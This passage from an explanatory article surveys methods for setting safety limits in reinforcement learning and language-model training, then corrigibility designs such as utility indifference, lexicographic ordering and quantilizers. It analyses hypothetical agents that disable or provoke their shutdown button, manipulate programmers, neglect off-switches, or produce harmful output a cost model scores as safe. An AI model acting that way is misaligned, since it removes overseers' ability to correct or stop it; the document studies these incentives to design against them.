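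In all four tasks that Stooke and colleagues examined closely, the proportional term reduced total violation during training across a wide range of K_I. Raising K_I alone also removed the swings, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Violations during training matter when a robot learns in the real world, because a collision does damage even if the final policy is safe.

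Damping can also solve a problem that the plain update can't. In the cosine example, every fixed weight fails and the plain update doesn't settle, but with enough damping, Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer at every limit they tried.

However, the gains depend on the scale of the reward, just as β does. If all rewards become ten times as large, the starting λ and all three gains must also grow tenfold for training to proceed the same way. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by measuring how strongly the reward and the cost push on the policy at each update, then rescaling them to push equally at λ = 1. When they multiplied the rewards in a navigation task by 0.1, 1 and 10, the learning curves were nearly identical.

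### Eight tasks and 2,480 training runs

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared these update rules in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using eight simulated tasks, four in navigation and four in moving fast without breaking a speed limit. They trained agents on each task with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, repeating every setting ten times. They then picked the fixed multiplier that best suited each of two cost limits and compared it with PID control and with the plain update, which they call gradient ascent. All their runs used Stooke and colleagues' rescaling.

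The table gives average return (total reward) and average cost near the end of training for some of the tasks:

| Task and cost limit | Chosen fixed λ | Gradient ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals, limit 10 | 5.8 at cost 8.5 | 6.6 at cost 9.1 | 22.3 at cost 27.5 |
| Reaching goals, limit 25 | 23.8 at cost 25.5 | 22.8 at cost 25.5 | 24.7 at cost 30.8 |
| Circling, limit 25 | 45.2 at cost 4.8 | 41.8 at cost 19.9 | 46.1 at cost 23.4 |
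| Two-legged walker, limit 25 | 2,669 at cost 3.0 | 3,128 at cost 22.6 | 3,132 at cost 29.8 |
| Half-cheetah, limit 400 | 4,089 at cost 284 | 2,940 at cost 315 | 3,366 at cost 387 |

In the first row, PID earned more than three times the return of gradient ascent, but its cost was nearly three times the permitted limit. Comparing returns alone would favor PID despite this violation.

No rule was best in all 16 combinations of task and limit. Among the methods whose average cost met the limit, gradient ascent had the highest return in seven combinations, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining combination, reaching goals with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit. Gradient ascent exceeded the limit in four combinations, by at most about 11%. PID and the fixed multiplier each exceeded it in seven.

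The comparison is less informative about well-tuned PID control. Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of gains, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and K_D at zero, which they describe as the most common configuration in practice. Gradient ascent used a much larger step size, 0.035, so the PID multiplier may have risen too slowly to meet the tighter limits. A developer who copied the common gains would still have had the same problem.

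A method that meets the limit on average across runs can still produce individual agents that break it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, but someone would then have to choose how much stricter to make it.

### Newer update rules and their own settings

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that PID gains rarely transfer well between tasks. Its rule, based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), estimates how much the cost is changing for reasons other than the multiplier, such as changes in the policy, and compensates for that change. It also starts with a loose limit near the agent's current cost and tightens it gradually. On a simulated racing-car task, agents trained with PPO exceeded the limit for 81% of training with the plain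 update, 72% with PID and 47% with the ADRC rule, though the figures varied widely between runs.

The new rule calculates a safe minimum for one of its gains automatically, but others are still set by hand. In a separate set of runs on the same task, lowering its proportional gain from 1 to 0.01 cut the share of training spent above the limit from 70% to 20%. In that comparison, PID spent 79% of training above the limit and the plain update 84%. The new rule beat both at every gain tried, but changing the gain made far more difference than switching between PID and the plain update. Raising the tightening speed from 0.1 to 0.25 increased the share above the limit from 33% to 63%.

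Another 2026 proposal, *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues), removes the step size by recalculating the multiplier λ from each batch with a smoothed formula. For a fixed policy, the exact multiplier is zero when the average cost is below the limit and the highest permitted value when it is above. With a limit of 25, a change in cost from 24.9 to 25.1 would switch the penalty from nothing to its maximum. Gradient ascent avoids this jump by changing λ a little at a time, which is why it needs a step size. The smoothed formula gives extra weight to the costs of high-scoring episodes, and it can start penalising the agent before its average cost reaches the limit.

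The method still has three hand-set numbers: a maximum for λ, a temperature τ that controls how much high-scoring episodes count, and a smoothing number β, which is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Yu and colleagues prove bounds that allow larger violations of the limit when β is small and a larger loss of reward when β is large, so β is partly an exchange rate between the two as well as a solver setting. Their proof that the method can find the exact best policy requires β to equal a ratio containing the right multiplier, which the developer didn't know.

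### A constraint on a chat model

*Safe RLHF* applies the Lagrangian method to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness data. The cost model scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero.

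Ideally, every answer would score zero or below. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that for every possible answer, so the method constrains the average instead:

average cost score + d ≤ 0

Someone has to choose d. Suppose nine answers score −2 and one very harmful answer scores +10. The average is −0.8, which meets the constraint at d = 0 even though one answer in ten is very harmful. At d = 1, the average must be −1 or lower, so the same answers would fail.

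This level is harder to interpret than a limit on collisions. Zero has a clear meaning, but the rest of the scale is in the cost model's own units, and an average score doesn't determine what share of answers is harmful. A limit such as "at most one harmful answer in 1,000" would be easier to understand and check.

The team trained Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model, in three rounds, adding new attack prompts from the second round on. Human evaluators found the result more helpful and less harmful than the original model, and the adjustable multiplier balanced the two aims better than a fixed weighting. The multiplier replaced only the weight between helpfulness and harm, so the KL coefficient and the coefficient on ordinary text still had to be chosen. The constraint also applies only to the cost model's scores. If the policy learns to write harmful answers that the cost model scores as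 safe, λ will fall even though the harm remains.

### Taking a threshold from examples

A developer can set a threshold directly from data, without training. Suppose a filter should flag at most 5% of harmless requests, and the developer has the filter's scores for 99 harmless examples. Conformal calibration uses the 95th smallest score as the threshold.

The reason is a matter of counting. If a new harmless request joins the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter flags it only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. For n examples and a permitted error rate δ, the general rule, as Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, state it, is:

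position in the sorted list = (n + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

This argument works for any distribution of scores, but it requires the 100 requests to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them was equally likely beforehand. Random samples from the same traffic meet this condition, but examples from last year or from another service usually don't. That is why Karne's thresholds flagged two to three times as much as intended on a second collection of chats.

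The guarantee holds only on average over the possible sets of examples, and a particular set of 99 could easily produce a threshold with an actual false positive rate anywhere from about 2% to 10%. The rule needs at least 19 examples to guarantee a rate of 5% and at least 999 to guarantee 0.1%. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many harmful requests the filter catches. A filter that separates harmful from harmless requests badly will meet its false positive target by missing most attacks, as Xiao's recalibrated email filter did.

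Kwon and colleagues use the rule in a shield for simulated robots. A model predicts where each proposed action will lead, conformal prediction sets the margin for error, and the shield blocks actions that don't leave that margin. Calibration removes the need to set the margin by hand, but the training objective still contains a hand-set weight on a safety term.

### What happens when the data shift

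*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tests calibration on a different decision, when to stop a reasoning model that writes out long intermediate steps before answering. It uses two thresholds. One stops the model when it seems confident, at the risk of a wrong answer. The other stops it when its confidence isn't rising fast enough, at the risk of abandoning a problem it would have solved. The user states an acceptable level for each risk, and a program finds thresholds that keep both risks within those levels on a validation set of problems with known answers.

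In one test, the team repeatedly drew about 50 validation problems from a pool of 1,011 competition maths problems. When a threshold only just met the risk target on those 50, the risk on the remaining problems was often above the target. When the program added a correction for the small sample, the risk on new problems stayed below the target. The correction is designed to keep the true risk within the target with a high probability, and the user must choose that probability as well as the target.

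Both the counting argument and this correction lose their guarantee if new problems come from a different source. When the team calibrated on problems with short reasoning and tested on problems with long reasoning, the threshold for stopping when confident still controlled its risk well, but the threshold for giving up did not, because its schedule depends heavily on reasoning length. When the data changed from maths to science questions, the risk stayed below target with the corrected thresholds but far exceeded it with the uncorrected ones.

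These results are milder than Karne's, perhaps because a correction for a small sample leaves a margin that can absorb some change in the data. Nobody designed that margin for the shift that occurred, so any protection it gave was luck. Calibration data can't show how different the next set of problems will be.

### Adjusting the weight during use

A system that still receives feedback after training can keep adjusting its coefficient. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) freezes a trained policy, multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λ × predicted cost), and then rescales the probabilities. After each episode, λ rises if the cost exceeded the budget and falls if it didn't. In five simulated environments, this lowered the average cost compared with the same kind of policy without the adjustment, but it also lowered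 the return in four of them. A person still has to set the maximum λ for each environment, and the method doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within its budget.

Overman and Bayati do obtain a guarantee for their AUP-style penalty on language-model agents, in which several overseers score each proposed action against a safe default. After every action, the system updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

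In the simplest case, the loss is 1 after a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, and α is the permitted long-run rate of bad outcomes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, each bad outcome raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless steps therefore cancel one bad outcome, so λ has no net change when one step in 20 has a bad outcome.

The guarantee follows from the fact that λ can't rise forever. Above some value, λ_safe, the penalty outweighs any benefit and the agent always takes the default action, which the proof assumes to be harmless. If bad outcomes kept occurring more often than α allows, λ would eventually pass λ_safe and they would stop. Adding up the updates over T steps, from a starting value λ₀, gives:

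average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

If λ_safe is 1, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the extra term is 11/T, which is 11 percentage points after 100 steps but only about 0.1 points after 10,000. The bound does not assume exchangeability, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. The system can do without that assumption because it observes its failures, whereas a fixed conformal threshold receives no feedback once it is in use.

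Overman and Bayati tested the method on text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers, each looking for one kind of fault, such as dishonesty. The results for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, were:

| Setting | Violation rate | Highest λ (average over runs) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
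| Always the safest action | 0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No oversight (λ = 0) | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

The violation rates followed the targets closely for such short runs, and nobody had to guess a new λ for each target. At the 15% target, the agent broke the rules much less often than the unrestricted agent and earned about as much. In a separate test on software repair, failure rates stayed within four percentage points of the targets. When the chance of a sabotaged proposal jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, the failure rate stayed within about two points of its target.

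Feedback was unusually easy to obtain in the game experiment. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations in every available action, and these counts determined both the loss and the safest action. The system could have avoided every violation it recognised by always taking the safest action, but it would have earned less reward. Real deployments rarely have such a detector. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors in the feedback average out over time and that short delays matter little, but a consistent bias doesn't average out. If a judge misses half of all failures, the true failure rate can settle at about twice the target.

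The method also depends on failures. λ falls after every harmless step, so the system loosens its restrictions until something goes wrong. This is tolerable if a failure is a lie in a text game, but not if a single failure could be catastrophic. Overman and Bayati say their method suits long-run failure rates better than very rare disasters, which need separate monitoring of individual actions.

### What people still have to choose

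These methods replace a coefficient or a raw threshold with a level, but most of them keep other numbers:

| Method | Level that a person states | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Lagrangian update | Cost limit | Step size, starting λ |
| PID control | Cost limit | Three gains |
| ADRC | Cost limit | Gains, tightening speed |
| Structural dual adaptation | Cost limit | Smoothing number β, temperature τ, maximum λ |
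| *Safe RLHF* | Average harm score, set through d | Settings of the multiplier's update, KL coefficient, coefficient on ordinary text |
| Conformal threshold | Error rate | Which examples to calibrate on |
| Adjustment during use | Long-run failure rate | Step size, starting λ, safe default action |

A limit in natural units, such as "at most 25 collisions", avoids much of the fragility of coefficients because it means the same thing whatever the scale of the rewards. People outside the development team can also understand the limit, dispute it and check whether the robot meets it.

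The limit alone doesn't show how much reward the agent gives up to meet it. In the circling task studied by Spoor and colleagues, tightening the limit below about 20 greatly reduced return, while loosening it above 20 gained very little. A developer who picks a limit without knowing this is still accepting a trade-off between reward and safety, but can't see how large it is. Once training has settled, the multiplier λ measures that trade-off. If the final λ is 0.8, permitting one more collision per episode would earn about 0.8 more points of reward, and the developer can then decide whether the limit is worth keeping.

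A limit also treats all permitted outcomes as equally good. Once a robot is under 25 collisions, the limit gives it no reason to reduce them to ten. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty works better for soft preferences like this, where the problem doesn't justify a sharp cut-off.

The remaining solver settings can still ruin a training run, as the PID results on the goal-reaching task showed. But the failure is easy to recognize, because the cost was 27.5 and the limit was 10. A poorly chosen fixed coefficient comes with no stated limit to compare the result with. The comparison also works only for costs that someone has thought to measure. If nobody listed a vase among the things to protect, the robot could break it without affecting the multiplier.

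## Can a safe agent be designed with no number to tune?

Limits and error rates are easier to understand than coefficients, but a person still has to choose them. Some alignment theorists have tried to design agents in which nobody has to weigh safety against the task. Utility indifference makes two outcomes equal in value. Under lexicographic ordering, the agent considers the task only when choosing between equally safe options. Quantilization keeps a number, but the agent samples from behaviour that people already trust instead of maximising.

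### Balancing an off-switch

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, its programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It earns a task reward if they leave the button alone and a separate reward, s, for shutting down if they press it.

Suppose the task is worth 10 points and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.3. The agent can let them decide, give up 1 point of task reward to disable the button, or give up 1 point to behave so alarmingly that they press it with probability 0.9. Its expected rewards are:

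- letting them decide: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × s
- disabling the button: 9
- provoking a shutdown: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × s

The agent disables the shutdown button if the shutdown reward, s, is below about 6.7, and provokes a shutdown if s is above about 10.2. A more capable agent might give up only 0.1 points to do either, and the safe range for s would then shrink to between 9.67 and 10.02. The fewer points the agent loses by manipulation, the closer s must be to 10, the value of the task. Even an s of 10 is far too low if the agent finds a way to earn 30 points.

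Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing the agent for tampering with the button would not solve the problem, because the agent would still have a reason to look for forms of tampering the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a correction that adjusts itself. In Armstrong's example, people have wired explosives to an AI system and want it not to care whether they go off. Setting the value of an explosion by hand would require knowing how much the system stands to gain by misbehaving. Armstrong instead shifts the value of one outcome until it equals the expected value of the other. In the shutdown problem, the agent's reward after a button press becomes:

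shutdown reward + (expected task reward if nobody presses − expected shutdown reward if somebody does)

With an expected task reward of 10 and a shutdown reward of 2, the correction is 8 and the total is 10. If the expected task reward rises to 30, the correction rises to 28. The units of the shutdown reward no longer matter, because the formula subtracts whatever that reward adds on average. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent will not give up any task reward just to change the chance of a button press. It also shuts down when somebody presses the button, since the correction doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards.

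### What an indifferent agent neglects

The same proof has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would lower its task reward by 0.01 points. Without that feature, a shutdown would leave the machines running, for a shutdown reward of minus one million.

| Software | Expected task reward | Expected shutdown reward | Correction | Total after a button press |
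|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines ignore the button | 10 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,010 | 10 |

The correction cancels the million-point loss, so the agent saves the 0.01 points and leaves the machines without a working off-switch.

The agent may also have an incentive to press its own button after bad luck. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss that gives the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. An agent that only watches the toss gets 5 points on average. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands on tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected task reward without a press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 points after tails as well. An agent that couldn't reach the button might instead commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment so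 that its programmers would press it.

Armstrong's original proof avoids this case by assuming an event whose probability the agent can't change, such as a quantum measurement. But an agent can change the probability that a programmer presses a button. Soares and colleagues suggest that calculating the expectations with counterfactuals instead of conditional probabilities might fix the coin-toss problem.

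They consider the machinery problem harder. If the agent is made to value its off-switch, someone must decide how much task reward it should give up to keep the switch working. Setting no limit is a bad answer, because the agent might spend enormous resources checking again and again that it could still shut down. Indifference removes the need for an exchange rate between running and stopping, but an exchange rate between the task and the upkeep of the off-switch is still missing.

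*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) avoids having to balance the shutdown reward by making shutdown the agent's goal. An agent that gained access to its own off-button would press it, so a successful escape from human control would end in a shutdown. The design deliberately accepts the incentive to seek shutdown that an excessive shutdown reward creates. The agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but the paper treats this danger as less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

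### Safety first, with the task as a tie-breaker

A lexicographic agent compares actions by safety first and uses task reward only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only when the first letters match. No amount of task reward can make up for any loss of safety, so the designer has no coefficient to set for trading one against the other.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that learn lexicographic policies. Constrained training needs a limit, such as 25 collisions per episode, and a designer may not know which limits are achievable. A lexicographic agent can aim to be as safe as possible without that knowledge.

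However, the safest option is often to do nothing. The delivery robot from the discussion of side effects earned the most reward on its fast route (impact 4), slightly less on its careful route (impact 1) and none by standing still (impact 0). If the robot must minimize impact before considering reward, it stands still, however valuable the delivery is.

Exact ties are also rare. Two routes may be equally safe, but an agent that learns from experience might estimate their safety at 0.9001 and 0.8999. Under a strict ordering, it would choose the first route even if the second earned a thousand times more reward. If the estimates contain any continuous random error, the probability of an exact tie is zero, so the task reward never affects the choice.

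Skalse and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, τ. One of their algorithms first keeps every action whose estimated safety is within τ of the best, then picks from these by task reward. Applied to the delivery robot, with safety measured by impact, this gives:

| Tolerance | Plans that remain | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 1 to just under 4 | Do nothing, careful route | Careful route |
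| 4 or more | All three | Fast route |

The tolerance works like a constraint level, except that it is measured from the best achievable safety instead of from zero. It is in the same units as safety, so a designer who rescales the task reward does not need to change it.

Choosing τ is still difficult. Skalse and colleagues' proof that their algorithm finds the correct policy requires τ to be greater than zero but smaller than any nonzero difference in value between two actions. They acknowledge that designers generally can't know how small τ must be in advance. Shrinking τ towards zero during training can also fail, because if τ shrinks faster than the value estimates settle, the agent may permanently treat two equally good actions as different.

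Their fallback guarantee works for any τ. In the long run, the policy's loss of safety compared with the best policy is at most:

τ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 at each step can lower the total safety score by up to 1 point. A similar bound holds for the second-ranked reward, but not for any ranked lower. A designer with only a safety score and a task score therefore gets more protection than one with five ranked aims.

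Skalse and colleagues set τ to 5% of the best estimated value in two environments and 0.1% in the third, a fiftyfold difference. In the third environment, they also tested tolerances from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and performance changed fairly gradually. Steps that large could have missed a sharp change among small values.

The ordering had mixed effects. In a grid with unsafe squares, where the agent sometimes moved in a random direction, one lexicographic algorithm was the safest tested but earned no reward. Two others were about as safe as two competing methods and earned more reward. These two enforce the ordering with Lagrange multipliers, so in effect they optimize a weighted sum whose weights change during training.

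In a simulated traffic junction, every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random. The lexicographic agents still learned to reach their destination more often, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. A designer who ranks safety first would probably prefer a car that stays parked when it can't learn to avoid collisions, though the agents' behavior may be acceptable in a simulation.

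### A strict ordering built from weights

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies the idea to the shutdown problem. An assistant can act without permission, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Five separate scores measure whether it defers to the person, keeps the off-switch usable, tells the truth, avoids lasting side effects and does its task.

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the agent actually maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights α₁ to α₅ in descending order. The proof requires gaps between the weights. One of the conditions is:

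α₄ × |c_min| > 2B × α₅

The task score lies between −B and B, so it can rise by at most 2B. The condition makes a side-effect penalty of size |c_min| outweigh that gain. If B = 1 and |c_min| = 0.1, the weight on side effects must be more than 20 times the weight on the task. If penalties as small as 0.01 should also outweigh the task, it must be more than 200 times the task weight. Side-effect penalties can take any value between 0 and 1, so no finite weight reproduces a strict ordering in every case.

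Larger gaps between the weights also protect against mistakes in learning. In the one-step version, Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure is at most C × error, where C is smaller when the gaps are wider. With B = 1 and |c_min| = 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 only just satisfy the conditions, and C is about 11. Weights of 100, 50, 41, 40 and 1 reduce C to about 0.54. But the error is measured in the units of the weighted total, so larger weights magnify it. A mistake of 0.01 in the deference score shifts the total by 0.34 points with the first set of weights and by 1 point with the second.

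The guarantee for agents that act over many steps is much more restrictive. It requires every margin to be larger than 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount and S is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. One of the margins is always smaller than α₄, whereas S is always larger than 4α₄, so the requirement can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't help, because both sides of the requirement grow by the same factor. An agent with a discount below 1/9 would value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one. The agents that Turner and colleagues trained to avoid side effects in grid worlds used a discount of 0.996.

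Nayebi acknowledges that the gaps are fixed in advance and suggests that adaptive gaps would reduce manual tuning. Still, the design includes a rule for how large the weights must be, and there is no such rule for β and λ. The rule is only as accurate as the designer's estimates of B, |c_min| and the learning error.

### Sampling from trusted behaviour

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took a different approach with the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these actions by a proxy reward, keeps the top-scoring fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. It imitates the trusted distribution when q = 1 and chooses the highest-scoring action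 in it as q approaches zero.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let D(a) be the trusted distribution's probability of action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. The quantilizer discards some actions and scales up the rest so that their probabilities sum to one. The actions it keeps had a total probability of q, so it multiplies each by 1/q. (If an action straddles the cut-off, the quantilizer keeps only part of it.) For every action:

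Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by the harm that each action does and adding up over all actions gives:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

At q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If trusted people would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would cause one at most once in 10,000.

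Suppose an agent has 1,000 equally likely plans for making money on the stock market. One plan crashes the market, which does 1,000 units of harm, but it ranks first under the proxy reward because it makes the most money.

| Agent | Number of plans it picks from | Chance of a crash | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 10 |
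| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Maximiser | 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

The expected harm equals the bound in both quantilizer rows, so proving a tighter bound would require knowing more about the plans. Taylor also showed that no strategy with the same limit on harm earns more proxy reward than a quantilizer.

Unlike β, q does not depend on the scale of the reward, because the quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions. In the earlier example of a chat model with one honest answer and one exploit, the reference model gave the exploit 0.1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would give it 10% of the time, whether the reward model scored it at 3 or 3 million. With a KL penalty and β = 0.2, the model gave the exploit 96% of the time at a score of 3. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee to the quantilizer, since an answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples. Choosing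 the best of 100 makes any answer at most 100 times as likely as it was under the reference model.

### When the bound is no help

The derivation assumes that harm is never negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines proxy rewards that overlook good effects as well as bad ones. If half of the trusted actions do 10 points of hidden harm and the other half do 10 points of hidden good, a quantilizer at q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half and do 10 points of harm every time. Yet the average hidden harm of the trusted actions is zero, which would make the quantilizer perfectly safe if the derivation applied. If the hidden benefits have no upper limit, the quantilizer has no safety guarantee.

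The bound also weakens when an agent makes many decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make any single action up to ten times as likely. If it chooses separately at each of ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to ten billion times as likely. This matters when actions that are harmless on their own cause harm in combination.

A designer can avoid this by ranking whole plans instead of single steps, so q applies only once. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with many steps. It uses an unknown penalty term in the reward to represent harms the designer can't see, and assumes that these harms are independent. It gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy.

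The most serious practical objection is that quantilizers are poorly suited to tasks people rarely manage. If only one human plan in a million would work, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will usually pick a plan that fails. Lowering q to one in a million would make success likely but raise the limit on harm to a million times that of the trusted distribution. According to MIRI, Taylor's reply is to allow strong optimisation only within a restricted domain where the agent's impact stays low. This may help with a narrow task, but someone must set the domain's boundary.

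Another worry is that an agent that settles for "good enough" might build a maximiser to do its work. A quantilizer can do this only if the trusted distribution assigns it some probability, and the quantilizer's probability of doing it is at most 1/q times that.

Carey tested quantilizers in three modified simulations, using human demonstrations as the trusted behaviour. In each, the proxy reward left out something that mattered. For example, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, although its real task was to move forward without falling. Agents that maximised the proxy leaned forward and fell over.

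Quantilizers did better on the true task than these maximisers in all three simulations. The comparison with plain imitation of the demonstrations was less favourable:

| Simulation | Demonstrations | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 3,835 | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Car in a valley | 901 | Somewhat worse |
| Video pinball | 380 | Somewhat worse |

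The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, where quantilizers did no better than imitation, possibly because there was too little data. The program had to learn the quantilizer's behaviour from the best demonstrations, and the top 1% of 380 games is only about four. A small q may be safe in theory but leave too few examples to learn from.

### Removed, moved or given a meaning

Rescaling the task reward was enough to make the tuned values of β and λ wrong, so it is a useful test of whether each design still depends on a tuned number.

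| Design | Was the number removed? | If all task rewards become ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Yes, between running and stopping | The correction adjusts automatically |
| Lexicographic ordering with a tolerance | No, it became τ | τ can stay the same |
| Nayebi's weighted ordering | No, it became the weight gaps | The gap between side effects and the task must grow tenfold |
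| Quantilizer | No, but q limits the increase in expected harm | q can stay the same |

Only utility indifference has no number to tune, and it leaves the designer no way to make the agent care more about keeping its off-switch working. A quantilizer still has a number, q, but the designer can calculate it from how much harm they can accept. If the trusted distribution causes 0.01 units of harm on average and the designer can accept 1 unit, q should be 0.01. To calculate this, the designer must estimate how much harm trusted people do, including harm that the proxy reward doesn't measure. If the true average is 0.05, the same q allows up to 5 units.

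## What happened when coefficients were removed from language-model training?

Quantilizers and indifferent agents exist mainly in proofs and small simulations, but researchers have also removed coefficients from methods for training real language models. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) removed them from a loss for preference training. That year, several developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning.

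### A preference loss without coefficients

DPO has a single coefficient, β. *SimPO* (2024) learns from the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers and drops DPO's reference model, but it has two coefficients:

loss = −log σ(β × [L(chosen) − L(rejected)] − γ)

Here L is an answer's log probability divided by its length in tokens, β scales the gap in L between the chosen and rejected answers, and γ sets a target margin. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the model reaches the target when the gap is 0.5. The chosen answer's tokens are then, on average, about 1.65 times as probable as the rejected answer's. Training acts more strongly to widen the gap when it is below the target than when it is above.

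SimPER has neither coefficient:

loss = exp(L(rejected)) − exp(L(chosen))

The quantity exp(L) is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives an answer's tokens. Its reciprocal is perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. If exp(L) is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.1 for the rejected one, the loss is −0.4.

SimPO pushes L up for the chosen answer and down for the rejected one with equal force. SimPER's push is proportional to exp(L), so in this example it pushes the chosen answer up five times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. The two answers often share words, so a strong push against the rejected answer can make the chosen one less likely too. In runs on Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, the chosen answers lost less probability under SimPER than under SimPO at several settings.

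Each of the two terms in SimPER's formula has an unwritten weight of 1. Both terms are average probabilities between 0 and 1, so the equal weights don't depend on an arbitrary reward scale. SimPER also has no penalty for drift, so it relies on the learning rate and the length of training to limit how far the model moves.

### SimPER against tuned rivals

Xiao and colleagues compared SimPER with six other preference methods on four models. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges whether the trained model's answers are better than those of a fixed baseline model. The rates correct for the advantage that long answers tend to have.

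| Model | DPO | SimPO | SimPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 37.8% |
| Llama3-8B-Base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 25.2% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 48.5% |

SimPER did best on all four models, though its lead of 0.9 points over SimPO on Mistral-7B-Base could easily be due to chance. It also had the best average rank on each model across ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, but its results on individual tests varied more. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, SimPER scored 68.6% on the school maths test GSM8K, against 50.7% for SimPO. But it scored only 55.7% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, against 60.7% for SimPO and 59.0% for DPO. It beat SimPO on TruthfulQA with the other three models. The DPO and SimPO results for Mistral-7B-Instruct are identical to two decimal places on four of the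 ten tests, which looks like a copying error.

Later tests raise doubts about how much a win over SimPO means. In *SLIME* (2026), Llama3.2-3B scored 4.2 out of 10 after SimPO training on MT-Bench, a benchmark of judged conversations, compared with 4.9 after DPO and 4.6 before preference training. *LSC-DPO* (2026) retested the Llama3-8B-Base models that SimPO's developers had released, using Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Every preference-trained model scored below the model it started from, although the same methods had looked good on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. Neither paper tested SimPER, but its largest wins over SimPO on instruction-following also come from AlpacaEval 2.

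The clearest benefit of SimPER is less tuning. Xiao and colleagues searched four learning rates for every method, plus three values of β for DPO, and two values of β and six of γ for SimPO. A full grid therefore takes 4 runs for SimPER, 12 for DPO and 48 for SimPO.

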